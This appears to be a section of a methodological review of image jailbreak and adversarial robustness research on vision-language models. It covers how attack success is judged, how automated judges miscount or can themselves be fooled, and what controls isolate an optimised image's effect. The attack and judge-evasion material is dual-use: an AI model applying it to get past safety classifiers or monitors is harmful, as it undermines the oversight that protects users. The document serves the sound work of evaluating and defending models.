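Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) state most of these choices explicitly in their comparison, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They built LLaVA 1.5 with eight different vision encoders, keeping the language model and basic training procedure the same. The attack was white-box and changed each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. It aimed to make the model answer harmless questions about a picture wrongly, so it tested misdescription.

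The attack had two versions. The weaker one used 100 steps of Croce and Hein's self-adjusting method against a single correct answer. The stronger one attacked several correct answers, then tried again at higher numerical precision on the images where it had failed. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of questions, with 500 images from each. It leaves out a larger version of the last encoder, which had similar results.

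| Vision encoder | Training against attacks | No attack | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 54.55% | 12.48% | 0.00% |
| FARE | CLIP, adjusted on attacked pictures | 48.54% | 25.92% | 14.19% |
| Sim-CLIP | CLIP, adjusted on attacked pictures | 46.37% | 21.77% | 13.12% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled pictures only | 36.60% | 19.08% | 10.12% |
| AdvXL-H | Web pictures with captions, then labelled pictures | 44.58% | 25.76% | 21.28% |
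| AdvXL-G | Web pictures with captions, then labelled pictures | 45.81% | 27.57% | 22.40% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web pictures with captions | 51.86% | 32.53% | 25.92% |

FARE and AdvXL-H are tied under the weaker attack, but AdvXL-H is 7 points ahead under the stronger one. The limit on pixel changes is the same in both columns, so the tie came from the weakness of the attack. On one of the four sets, FARE and Sim-CLIP were also tied at about 23% under the weaker attack but scored 8.08% and 12.80% under the stronger one.

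One of the standard checks would have shown that the weaker attack was inadequate, even without the stronger attack for comparison. A larger limit can't make the best possible attack less effective, yet on questions about text in pictures, the undefended CLIP model's score rose from 6.20% with a limit of 4 levels to 6.52% with a limit of 8. The weaker attack had therefore missed perturbations that would have lowered the score. The stronger attack brought this score to zero.

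Malik and colleagues' white-box attacks pass the transfer check. On a captioning task where undefended CLIP scores about 120 without an attack, white-box images lowered the score of the model with AdvXL-H to 44. Images transferred from models with three other encoders left it at 93 or more. The three other encoders they tested this way showed the same pattern.

The results suggest that adversarially training an encoder on a very large set of captioned images protects a VLM better than fine-tuning an existing CLIP encoder. FARE and Sim-CLIP have to keep their output close to CLIP's to fit into existing models, and Malik and colleagues argue that this limits their robustness. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the ordinary CLIP encoder, so size doesn't explain its advantage.

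Further training on attacked pictures changed the projector and the language model but not the encoder. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, this training raised accuracy by 1.5 points under the weaker attack and by 4.3 points under the stronger one, so a weak attack can also hide a real improvement. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the same training cut accuracy without an attack from 54.5% to 36.5% and left accuracy under the stronger attack at zero.

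Adding a robust encoder to a fragile one doesn't help much either, because the attacker needs only one vulnerable path to the language model. In a separate captioning test with the weaker attack, a model with AdvXL-G scored 75.58, one with CLIP scored 8.36, and one with both encoders scored 10.88.

These encoders are robust to small optimised changes, but not necessarily to other kinds of change. When Malik and colleagues increased artificial fog from light to heavy, the captioning score fell by 14% with CLIP and by 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L.

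Their jailbreak test is less convincing. They optimised images with larger limits on the pixel changes, paired them with about 1,200 provocative texts, and counted the responses that an automated classifier rated as toxic:

| Model | Limit of 16 | Limit of 64 | Limit of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
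| AdvXLCLIP-L with further training on attacked pictures | 196 | 252 | 261 |

Every image that satisfies a limit of 16 also satisfies a limit of 128, so the count for CLIP should not fall from 573 to 541. The attack evidently did not find the best images at the larger limits. At 128, FARE looks worse than the undefended model, perhaps only because the attack happened to work better on FARE.

The advantage of AdvXLCLIP-L is large at every limit and is probably real, but its size is uncertain because an attack that fails to find more effective images on CLIP may also fail to find them on the defended models. The counts also lack a baseline without an optimised image, so they don't show how many of the toxic responses the attack caused.

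Malik and colleagues were more cautious about another defence, which adds random noise to each picture before an undefended model processes it. Random noise is a classic cause of gradient masking, so they also ran an adaptive attack that averaged the gradient over many noisy copies. The noise still raised accuracy from near zero to about the level of the robust models. However, they report that it does not protect against attackers who know the whole system and adapt fully to it, and they recommend it only where the attacker doesn't know how the picture will be processed. It offers no protection against someone who runs a downloaded copy of the model, because they can leave the noise out.

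## What counts as a successful attack

An attack's success rate depends on which responses count as successes, and researchers define this in very different ways. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the criteria used in seven studies of text jailbreaks. One study counts every response that contains no refusal phrase as a success. Two check whether the response answers the request, two check whether it breaks a company's safety policy, and two grade how harmful it is along with a second quality, such as clarity. The same response can therefore count as a success under one criterion but not under another.

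### Seven responses and five criteria

An invented example shows how much the criteria can differ. Suppose a model has a rule against revealing how a detective novel ends, and an attacker optimises an image to make the model reveal the ending. The target text is "Sure, here is the ending of the novel." In the novel, the gardener stole the necklace and hid it in a flowerpot.

| Response | No refusal phrase | Matches the target text | Lenient classifier | Graded rubric (0 to 1) | Person who has read the novel |
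|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't reveal the ending." | fail | fail | fail | 0 | fail |
| "The last chapter is worth reading for yourself." | success | fail | fail | 0 | fail |
| "Lamp the greenhouse seventeen lamp the." | success | fail | fail | 0 | fail |
| "Sure, here is the ending of the novel." | success | success | success | 0.25 | fail |
| "The gardener took the necklace and hid it in a flowerpot." | success | fail | success | 1 | success |
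| "I'm sorry to spoil it, but the gardener took the necklace." | fail | fail | success | 0.75 | success |
| "The cook took the necklace and hid it in the oven." | success | fail | success | 1 | fail |
| Success rate | 71% | 14% | 57% | 43% | 29% |

Searching for refusal phrases is the loosest criterion in common use. It takes very little compute, always gives the same result for the same response, and works reasonably well on a model that either refuses in stock phrases or helps. Jailbreaks often produce something in between. Huang and colleagues put 60 harmful questions through 11 text-jailbreak methods, sent the results to GPT-4o mini and discarded every response that contained a refusal phrase. They labelled the remaining 330 by hand, and counted a response as a success only if the model had understood the question and answered it completely. Their published figures imply that 73 of the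 330 (22%) met this standard, whereas a search for the same refusal phrases would have counted all 330 as successes.

Phrase matching can also be too strict, as with the apologetic answer in the table. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a text attack that scored zero on every model under it but up to 43% on GPT models under another judge.

The likelihood of the target text is harder to place on a scale from loose to strict, because it can be high when a model only restates the request and doesn't capture real help given in other words. Schaeffer and colleagues measured it on their test requests because it is quick to compute and doesn't require generating a response. On the three near-copies of a surrogate where an image partly transferred, the loss, which falls as this likelihood rises, fell only slightly although the ratings rose a great deal, so the loss alone would have shown almost no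 transfer.

Harm classifiers are models trained to label text as harmful or harmless. Llama Guard, for example, checks text against the categories of harm in its written policy and can miss harms outside them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried Llama Guard 2 and the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of text jailbreaks, but dropped both because the labels often conflicted with their own reading of the responses.

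With a graded rubric, a general-purpose language model gives each response a score instead of a yes or no. In StrongREJECT, one of the best-known rubrics, the score depends on whether the model refused and on how specific and convincing the response is. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus describe how harmful and helpful a response was, then rate it from 1 to 5. They called this rating the harmful-yet-helpful score. For one of their three sets of requests, they had also used Claude 3 Opus to select the target responses, keeping only the candidate pairs of request and response that it rated 5. For that set, the image was therefore trained on text that the judge had already given the top rating, which may have raised the scores somewhat on both surrogates and targets.

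Huang and colleagues tested several of these judges on their 330 responses. The two right-hand columns below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall they report.

| Judge | Real successes it accepted | Failures it accepted | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 100% | 0% | 22% |
| JailbreakRadar's judge | 99% | 91% | 92% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 85% | 21% | 35% |
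| HarmBench's instructions for a general model | 81% | 21% | 34% |
| StrongREJECT's rubric | 26% | 3% | 8% |
| Phrase search followed by Llama Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JailMeter | 95% | 2% | 22% |

The reported ASR for identical responses ranges from 0% to 92%, depending on the judge. The judge in JailbreakRadar, another benchmark, counts almost any response with a willing tone as a success. StrongREJECT's rubric errs in the opposite direction, which Huang and colleagues attribute to abstract criteria that make the judge cautious. Accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a judge. The combination with Llama Guard labelled every response a failure and so missed all the real successes, but its accuracy was 77.88% because 78% of the responses were failures.

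JailMeter does best because it judges only the parts of the response that bear on the original question. But it also has an advantage, since Huang and colleagues wrote both the judge and the definition of success it had to match. They also left out the easy refusals, so the other judges would do better on an ordinary mix of responses. These results are for text jailbreaks, which often wrap the harmful request in a story or a puzzle, and responses to an optimised image may contain less of this extra material. In the image test by Chen and colleagues, Llama Guard flagged about a third of the responses from the surrogate, so it did detect successes there, although it may have missed some on the targets.

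### Stricter criteria and human review

A stricter criterion, which counts an attack as successful only if the model gives useful help, can make a less capable model look more robust. When Huang and colleagues ran their 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models, some smaller models had lower success rates than larger ones because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions and went off topic. The stricter criterion is reasonable for judging how much harm somebody could do with the model today, but it is a poor measure of how well the model's safety training holds. Reporting the share of refusals next to the share of useful answers would separate the two.

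An average grade can also differ from a success rate. If ten responses all get a 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, their average rescaled to run from 0 to 1 is 0.5, but their success rate is zero if success requires a score above 0.5.

Human review comes closest to the true criterion, but it requires a definition of success just as automated judging does. Chouldechova and colleagues read Llama 3's answers to the ten requests about political activities that they had compared with OpenAI's policy. One request asked for persuasive scripts for phoning constituents. The model supplied a template so generic that they doubted anyone could call it persuasive. The policy barred campaign material aimed at specific groups, and the template wasn't aimed at any. Careful readers could easily disagree about whether the attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that even a judge's accuracy has no clear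 meaning until researchers write down what they mean by success.

Readers may also be unable to tell whether an answer is correct. In the invented example, only someone who knows the novel can see that the cook is innocent. With a real harmful request, checking the answer may require an expert and may be dangerous. According to Huang and colleagues, Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as biology and mathematics, and then testing whether the jailbroken models answered correctly. Huang and colleagues object that such questions may not resemble real malicious requests.

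### The dispute over a reported transfer

The choice of criterion is central to a disagreement about whether image jailbreaks have already transferred. Niu, Ren and colleagues reported in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024) that theirs did. Their paper was the only one with a plain "yes" for jailbreaks alone among the 18 earlier papers that Schaeffer and colleagues tabulated.

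Niu, Ren and colleagues optimised images jointly on three versions of MiniGPT-4 and tested them on MiniGPT-v2, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the paper distinguishes three types of success. In the first, the model answers the request with harmful content. In the second, the response partly addresses the request and partly describes harmful content in the image. In the third, the model repeats or rephrases the request and adds little. Niu, Ren and colleagues focus on the sum of the three and note that some models score highly on one type and some on another. Adding them up is defensible because in all three the model no longer refuses, although its developers trained it to.

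Schaeffer and colleagues had used one of the same sets of requests, AdvBench, and found no such transfer. They write that they aren't sure why and offer five conjectures:

1. The judges differ. Niu, Ren and colleagues count any response that doesn't begin with a listed refusal phrase, so an image that makes a model produce nonsense counts as a jailbreak. Schaeffer and colleagues require positive evidence of harmful help.
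2. The definitions differ. Two of the three types of success don't require a useful answer, and Schaeffer and colleagues could not find out how the paper sorts responses into the types.
3. The paper gives no baseline refusal rates, so it is hard to tell what the image contributed. Schaeffer and colleagues took its example of strong transfer, in which LLaVA writes a fake news article about a political candidate, and sent LLaVA the same request with no image. The response was almost identical.
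4. The differences may be noise. Success rates in the paper often differ by about 5 points, while Schaeffer and colleagues saw scores fluctuate by about 10 points from random sampling alone, even without an attack. The rate for LLaVA, about 25%, is also close to what they measured on their own models without an attack.
5. The starting images differ. Niu, Ren and colleagues began with a harmful picture, such as a grenade, and asked about a related subject, such as making a bomb. If a response counts when it merely discusses the picture, this could inflate the rate.

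The first, second and fifth conjectures reinforce one another. A model that describes a grenade in a picture hasn't refused, and under the broad definition it has been jailbroken. The third conjecture is the most concrete. It concerns only one response from one model, but Niu, Ren and colleagues chose that example to illustrate transfer.

The noise argument is sound. With 100 requests and a true rate of 25%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 6, so a gap of 5 points is very weak evidence of a real difference. The comparison with the baseline is weaker, because Schaeffer and colleagues compare a rate based on refusal phrases with scores from their own, stricter scheme, and they name LLaVA 1.5 where the paper tested the original LLaVA.

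The conjectures give good reasons to doubt the reported transfer, but they don't show that the images had no effect. Rescoring the original responses with a strict rubric, alongside responses to an unaltered picture, would probably settle most of the dispute. Until then, the paper is weak evidence that an image can make an unrelated VLM give harmful help, and somewhat better evidence that an image can stop such a model from refusing in the usual words.

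### How a judge's errors change the success rate

Suppose researchers do agree on a definition. An automated judge will still make mistakes, and their effect on the ASR is easy to calculate. As before, α is the true success rate. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. A share α of all responses are real successes, and the judge accepts TPR · α of them. The other 1 − α are failures, and it accepts FPR · (1 − α) of those. Chouldechova and colleagues add the two parts:

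expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

For HarmBench's trained classifier in the test by Huang and colleagues, this gives 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.21 × 0.78 ≈ 0.35. Almost half of the attacks that the classifier counted as successes had failed.

If a judge made the same errors on every model, it would distort the rates but keep the models in the right order, as long as its TPR was higher than its FPR. The trouble starts when its errors differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe models, each with a true success rate of 0.5, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. These are the error rates that their figures imply:

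| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy of the judge | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Model B looks 14 points less safe because the judge undercounts successful attacks on model A and overcounts them on model B. Testing more requests would not close this gap, and the bias does not show in the judge's overall accuracy.

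Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for model B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5.

The correction also magnifies the random error in the ASR, because it divides by TPR − FPR. The factor is about 1.7 in this example, but it would be more than 12 for JailbreakRadar's judge, whose two rates are nearly equal. Both rates must also be estimated from human-labelled responses, separately for each model and attack. Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence check about 100 responses by hand. That is enough to expose a bad judge but not to measure its error rates precisely. If only five of the 100 responses are real successes, the TPR is estimated from just those five.

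False positives distort the ASR most when the true rate is low, as it usually is in transfer tests. Suppose an image works on 2% of requests, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. The expected ASR is 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the counted successes are false. Subtracting the ASR for an ordinary photograph removes this error only if the judge is equally reliable with both images. If the optimised image makes the model ramble, the judge's FPR may be higher on those responses than on responses to the photograph.

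### Why judges err more on some models

Chouldechova and colleagues collect several cases in which a judge's errors depended on the model or the attack. Claude 2.1 refused in an unusual way that both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook for harmful output, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In the 2023 comparison of GCG with changing the sampling settings, the judge counted responses containing only a marker for unknown text or the end of the response as successful attacks, until the researchers filtered them out. Attacks that append gibberish may confuse a model into making up an answer, which some judges then count as a success.

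HarmBench found that attack success rates fall when models write longer responses. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge causes this drop, since adding text to the end of a harmful answer is unlikely to make it harmless. Beyer and colleagues found that judges had a higher false positive rate on models defended with Circuit Breakers, so a comparison without human checks would make this defence look less effective than it is.

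Such errors can reverse a ranking of models. In one set of results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave the same attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

Beyer and colleagues found a similar problem in OpenAI's published comparison of its o1 model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests. By their reading of a chart, the automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a gap that chance would produce about four times in a thousand. Human scorers rated 92% and 90% as safe, a gap that chance would produce more than a third of the time. If the human scorers were right and the automated judge caught every harmful response, it wrongly flagged about 5% of o1's safe responses and 12% of Claude's.

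In the largest comparison of judges, Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 language models with 300 requests from HarmBench, and scored all 5,269,564 responses with both HarmBench's classifier and a small model trained to apply StrongREJECT's rubric. The StrongREJECT judge gave lower success rates throughout, as its stricter definition would suggest. The gap between the two judges varied, so the choice of judge could affect rankings. It reached 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, and differed markedly even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

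A gap of that size can make two models look different under one judge when they score the same under another. Suppose HarmBench's classifier gives both models a 60% success rate. If the StrongREJECT judge is 2 points lower on one and 24 points lower on the other, it gives 58% and 36%. Beyer and colleagues had no human labels for these responses, so their study can't show which judge is more accurate, only that at least one is often wrong. They recommend reporting results from more than one common judge, which takes little compute compared with running the attacks.

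### False positives over many tries

Best-of-many counting makes false positives much worse, because the judge gets a new chance to err on every try. Take a request on which the attack never works. If the judge has an FPR of 2% and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 50 responses is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

So an attack that never succeeds would score about 64%. To keep this figure below 5%, the judge would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%. The judge's errors tend to cluster on particular requests and kinds of response, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but few researchers measure it.

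Judges can be reliable enough when failed attacks are easy to recognise. With 100 images for each request, Lin and colleagues counted only 2% of requests on GPT-5 as successes, so their judge can't have made many false positives there. A judge is more likely to err when a model half complies or rambles than when it plainly refuses.

Beyer and colleagues conclude that best-of-many studies should account for the judge's false positive rate when testing for significance, and that people should check the counted successes wherever possible. This check is often less work than it sounds, because a reader can stop at the first genuine success for each request.

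### Attacks on the judge

Attackers can also target the judge, since it is itself a model. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* that barely visible changes to a picture raised its scores from multimodal judges. The increase ranged from less than 1 point to more than 35 on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and the scoring procedure. Those judges were rating how well a picture matched a description, not whether a response was harmful.

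If the judge receives the image as well as the response, an image that disrupts the surrogate might also disrupt the judge, especially if both are built on the same VLM. The success rate would then measure both effects. Most jailbreak studies avoid this problem because their judge reads only the text of the response. A text-only judge can still be fooled by a misleading response, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could write text to fool JailMeter.

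An attack can also exploit a judge unintentionally. If researchers use the judge to pick the most promising of many responses, they also select for its mistakes. It is safer to select with one model and score with another. When Chouldechova and colleagues did this in their rerun of the 2023 experiment with changed sampling settings, the best-of-many success rate fell only modestly, so the judge's mistakes had not contributed much there.

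### Scoring misdescription attacks

The judge doesn't have to assess harm in a misdescription attack, but researchers must still decide how wrong a description has to be to count as a success. The attack meets the loosest criterion if the model's answer becomes incorrect. A stricter criterion requires the model to describe a different picture that the attacker chose.

For the stricter criterion, Li and colleagues and Nie and colleagues both set a threshold on a language model's similarity rating. The rating handles different wordings well, but the threshold is arbitrary. The two groups chose different thresholds, so their headline success rates are not comparable. A description that blends the two pictures, such as the sheep in a motorboat, can score above or below the threshold.

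Counting keywords from the chosen picture is easier to check, but a simple search misses synonyms and would count "there is no dog" as a mention of a dog. The success rate also depends heavily on how many keywords are required. For Li and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o, it was 82 percentage points lower when every keyword had to appear than when they scored by similarity.

Studies of the looser kind have to deal with pictures that the model gets wrong even without an attack. Yu and colleagues count only those that it originally got right. In their main test, a model receives a picture and has to find the matching caption among many, or the reverse. The attack succeeds if the correct match was in first place before the attack and isn't afterwards:

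ASR = (matches that lost first place) / (matches that were in first place before the attack)

Suppose a model ranks the right caption first for 70 of 100 pictures, and the attack makes it get 35 of those wrong. The attack success rate (ASR) is 35/70, or 50%. If the other 30 pictures stayed wrong, counting every wrong answer after the attack would give 65%, which includes 30 errors the attack didn't cause. The ASR also counts any fall from first place as a full success, whether the correct caption drops to second or to last.

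For longer outputs, Yu and colleagues report how far an average score falls. They optimised their attack for caption matching, then tested it on a model that writes captions. CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption agrees with captions written by people, fell 58%, from 133.3 to 56.3. SPICE, which compares the objects and relations that the captions mention, fell 50%, from 23.8 to 11.9. On a third task, marking the part of a picture that a phrase refers to, accuracy fell from 58.46% to 44.31% on one set of test pictures. An answer counts as correct if the marked area and the true area overlap by at least half of their combined area. None of these averages shows how many pictures the model described wrongly, because a drop of half could mean that every caption got somewhat worse or that half of them became useless.

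Counting only the pictures that a model originally got right can also mislead when the models differ in ability. Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 pictures right before an attack and 45 afterwards, while model B gets 40 right before and 24 afterwards. The ASR is 50% for A and 40% for B, so B looks more robust. But A still describes almost twice as many pictures correctly under attack, and B's 40 were probably the easy ones. A report should therefore give accuracy before and after the attack alongside the ASR, or compare the models only on pictures that both got right before the attack.

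## How much of the success is due to the image

A target model may comply with a request even without the image, or because of the text sent with it, so a high success rate doesn't by itself show that the image was responsible. Even a perfect judge can't rule out these explanations, because it only scores responses. Researchers need control conditions, in which they send the same requests with part of the attack left out.

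### Control conditions

Many image attacks also change the text of the request, so the right control depends on which part of the attack a researcher wants to measure.

| Control condition | What the full attack's extra success measures |
|---|---|
| Plain request, no image | Everything the attacker added |
| Plain request with a blank image or ordinary photograph | The added text and the optimised content of the image |
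| The attack's text, no image | The image, including any effect of simply having a picture |
| The attack's text with random noise of the same size | Only what the optimisation put into the image |

For a bounded attack, noise of the same size means random changes to the same photograph within the same ε. Schaeffer and colleagues used a control similar to the one in the last row. They compared each optimised image with its starting image, which was either random noise or a photograph.

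The contributions of text and image can be written as a sum. Let S(t, x) be the success rate with text t and image x. The text is either the plain request p or the attack's text a, and x is 1 with the optimised image and 0 without it. Then

S(a, 1) − S(p, 0) = [ S(a, 0) − S(p, 0) ] + [ S(a, 1) − S(a, 0) ]

The first bracket is the gain from the text, and the second is the gain from adding the image to that text. The split depends on which is added first. Suppose the success rate is 10% with the plain request, 10% with only the text changed, 10% with only the image added, and 70% with both. The image's gain is 60 points if it is added last, but zero if it is added first. The attack needs both parts, and a researcher can find this out only by testing all four combinations.

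The optimised image with the plain request is the combination researchers most easily overlook. Wang and colleagues tested it, and their image did much worse on the larger fine-tuned model without the extra instruction.

### Splitting the results of Cui and colleagues

Cui and colleagues report enough conditions to try to separate the effect of their universal image from that of the text. Their full attack also rewords each request to ask for steps and tells the model to begin its answer with a set phrase. They used this text both to optimise the image and to test it.

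One control removed the image and used only text. Its results differ so much from the no-attack rates that this text almost certainly included the added wording. Neither the paper nor its appendix defines the no-attack condition. It was presumably the plain request, but it is unclear whether a blank image came with it. The paper reports no test with random noise.

These are the SafeBench results for the four target models that appear in both sets of results, with gains in percentage points:

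| Target model | No attack | Text alone | Full attack | Gain over no attack | Gain over text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | 80.32% | 92.06% | 88.25% | +7.93 | −3.81 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.86% | 51.11% | 72.70% | +49.84 | +21.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 14.29% | 12.38% | 60.32% | +46.03 | +47.94 |
| GLM-4.1V | 46.03% | 7.62% | 66.03% | +20.00 | +58.41 |
| Average | 40.88% | 40.79% | 71.83% | +30.95 | +31.03 |

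Both baselines give an average gain of about 31 points, but only because the text's effects on individual models happen to cancel out. Compared with no attack, the text alone raised success by 12 points on LLaVA 1.6 and 28 on Qwen-VL-Chat, and lowered it by 2 on Qwen2.5-VL and 38 on GLM-4.1V.

The two baselines give similar results only on Qwen2.5-VL, where the image accounts for nearly all of the gain. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the text accounts for more than half of the gain. On LLaVA 1.6, the attack did slightly better without its image.

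GLM-4.1V's result is the hardest to explain. The set phrase may have made the model refuse requests it would otherwise have answered. Alternatively, the no-attack condition may have included a blank image, and GLM-4.1V may comply more often when given any image.

Some of the other results fit the second explanation. An older attack's image jailbroke its own surrogate on only 0.95% of SafeBench requests, so there was practically no jailbreak to transfer. Yet success on GLM-4.1V was 67.62% with that image, slightly higher than with the new one.

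The version of the new attack without image constraints is also useful here. It used an optimised image that looks like noise, so it can stand in, imperfectly, for the missing noise control:

| Target model | SafeBench, text alone | SafeBench, unconstrained image | SafeBench, full attack | AdvBench, text alone | AdvBench, unconstrained image | AdvBench, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
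| LLaVA 1.6 | 92.06% | 83.81% | 88.25% | 91.15% | 80.00% | 92.88% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 51.11% | 49.21% | 72.70% | 10.38% | 27.69% | 71.92% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.38% | 27.30% | 60.32% | 0.38% | 2.31% | 35.77% |
| GLM-4.1V | 7.62% | 47.62% | 66.03% | 2.12% | 9.42% | 30.00% |

On SafeBench, the finished image added 58 points on GLM-4.1V, and 40 of those points also appeared with the unconstrained image. Some of those 40 may be real transfer, since the unconstrained image was optimised too. But much of the increase may come from having any picture at all, in which case the gain of 20 points over no attack is a more accurate estimate than 58.

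The AdvBench results are easier to interpret because, apart from LLaVA 1.6, the target models complied with at most 2% of requests without an attack. On GLM-4.1V, the full attack scored 28 points higher than both baselines and 21 higher than the unconstrained image. On Qwen2.5-VL, it scored 33 to 36 points higher in every comparison. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the text contributed something, but the finished image added another 62 points. So the image transfers to these three models, including one from another developer.

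With LLaVA 1.6, by contrast, almost all of the increase in success came from the text. Its success rate on AdvBench rose from 21.35% with no attack to 91.15% with the text alone, and to 92.88% when the image was added. The percentages are consistent with 520 requests, so the text added 363 successes and the image added nine. The large improvement in the quality of LLaVA 1.6's answers under the full attack probably also came from the text.

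Cui and colleagues argue that their method doesn't depend on the specific wording, because its success rate on GLM-4.1V was between 66% and 72% with each of three set phrases. This shows that the choice of phrase matters little, but not that the attack would work without one, since all three versions included a phrase. They also give no text-only results for Kimi-VL or the commercial models, so we don't know how much of the gains on those models came from the image.

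### Targets that comply anyway

A target with a high baseline rate can't provide much evidence of transfer. On SafeBench, even a perfect attack could gain only 20 points on LLaVA 1.6. Once the text had raised the rate to 92.06%, an image could add at most 8 points, so an image that transferred well would give results similar to one that did nothing.

The full attack's success rates on both benchmarks are highest for LLaVA 1.6, even though the image contributed least on that model. A reader who looked only at those rates would take LLaVA 1.6 for the clearest case of transfer. Cui and colleagues point out that text alone can produce harmful responses from this model.

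Such a target also distorts averages. Without LLaVA 1.6, the average gain from adding the image to the text rises from 31 to 43 points on SafeBench and from 32 to 42 on AdvBench. Researchers should therefore decide before the attack what baseline rate would exclude a target, because dropping models afterwards makes it easy to pick a favourable average.

A high baseline can also come from the choice of requests. LLaVA 1.6 had a no-attack rate of 80% on SafeBench but 21% on AdvBench. A researcher could keep the model and test it only on requests that it reliably refuses in the control condition. This requires several control responses per request, because a single refusal may be due to chance. The success rate would then apply only to those requests.

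### Ways to measure the gain

The simplest measure is the difference in success rate between the attack and the control, in percentage points. It is easy to understand, but it favours targets with low baselines because their rates have more room to rise.

An alternative is to ask what share of the failures in the control condition became successes. If S₀ is the control rate and S₁ the attack rate, researchers can estimate this share as

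(S₁ − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

Models can rank differently depending on whether the attack's gain is measured in points or as a share of the largest possible gain. Compared with no attack, the full attack gained 8 points on LLaVA 1.6 and 20 on GLM-4.1V. These were 40% and 37% of the possible gain, respectively, so LLaVA 1.6 was slightly more vulnerable by the second measure.

The formula also assumes that no request succeeds in the control condition and then fails under attack. With text alone as the control, it gives −48% for LLaVA 1.6, although a share of failures cannot be negative.

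A paired table avoids this problem by showing what happened to each request in both conditions. The SafeBench percentages for LLaVA 1.6 correspond to 290 successes out of 315 with text alone and 278 with the image added. Very different tables are consistent with these totals, including these two extremes:

| Text alone | With the image | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 278 | 253 |
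| Success | Failure | 12 | 37 |
| Failure | Success | 0 | 25 |
| Failure | Failure | 25 | 0 |

In the first case, the image spoiled 12 requests that had worked without it and turned none of the 25 failures into successes. That would be good evidence that the image hurt the attack, since chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 2,000 times. In the second case, the image turned all 25 failures into successes but spoiled 37 requests that had worked without it. That would be much weaker evidence, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The published rates aren't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

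Even a paired table can mislead if the model samples its responses at random, because the outcomes of some requests will change between two runs of the same condition. Running the control twice shows how many changes to expect without any attack. It also helps to record how requests failed. Cui and colleagues found direct refusals, responses that agreed and then refused, and irrelevant output, with no consistent pattern across models. An image that turns refusals into irrelevant output has changed the model's behaviour, but a table of successes and failures would not show it.

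### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops benchmarks for the AI industry, uses a paired comparison in its standard jailbreak test. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, introduced its main measure, the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses without an attack − share of safe responses under attack

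Each model receives plain requests and then altered versions of them, and the same automated judge scores both. In an example from MLCommons, a model that responds safely 80% of the time normally and 60% under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points.

This first version included images, with a baseline of 200 pictures each paired with two short texts. The picture and text are hazardous only in combination, such as a picture of a bleach container with a question about whether to drink it. The average gap was 25.27 points for five VLMs and 19.81 for 39 models tested on text alone.

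The natural control in this test is the unaltered picture, because removing the picture would also remove the hazard. Goel and colleagues distinguish attacks that alter the text, the image or both, but a single average gap can't show how much the text and the image each contributed.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) covers only text and excludes attacks that require access to a model's weights. It therefore doesn't measure robustness to optimised images, though researchers could apply the same paired method to them.

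Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with 264 requests and report results for 11 attacks. They chose requests that had produced an unsafe response from at least two of 12 systems, and favoured those that most of the systems handled safely. This is a sensible way to avoid high baselines, but the baseline rates therefore don't represent ordinary harmful requests.

The attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. Three models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have failed to understand the altered requests or recognised them as jailbreaks, or that the judge may have misclassified the responses. GLM-4.1V's low success rate with text alone could have a similar cause.

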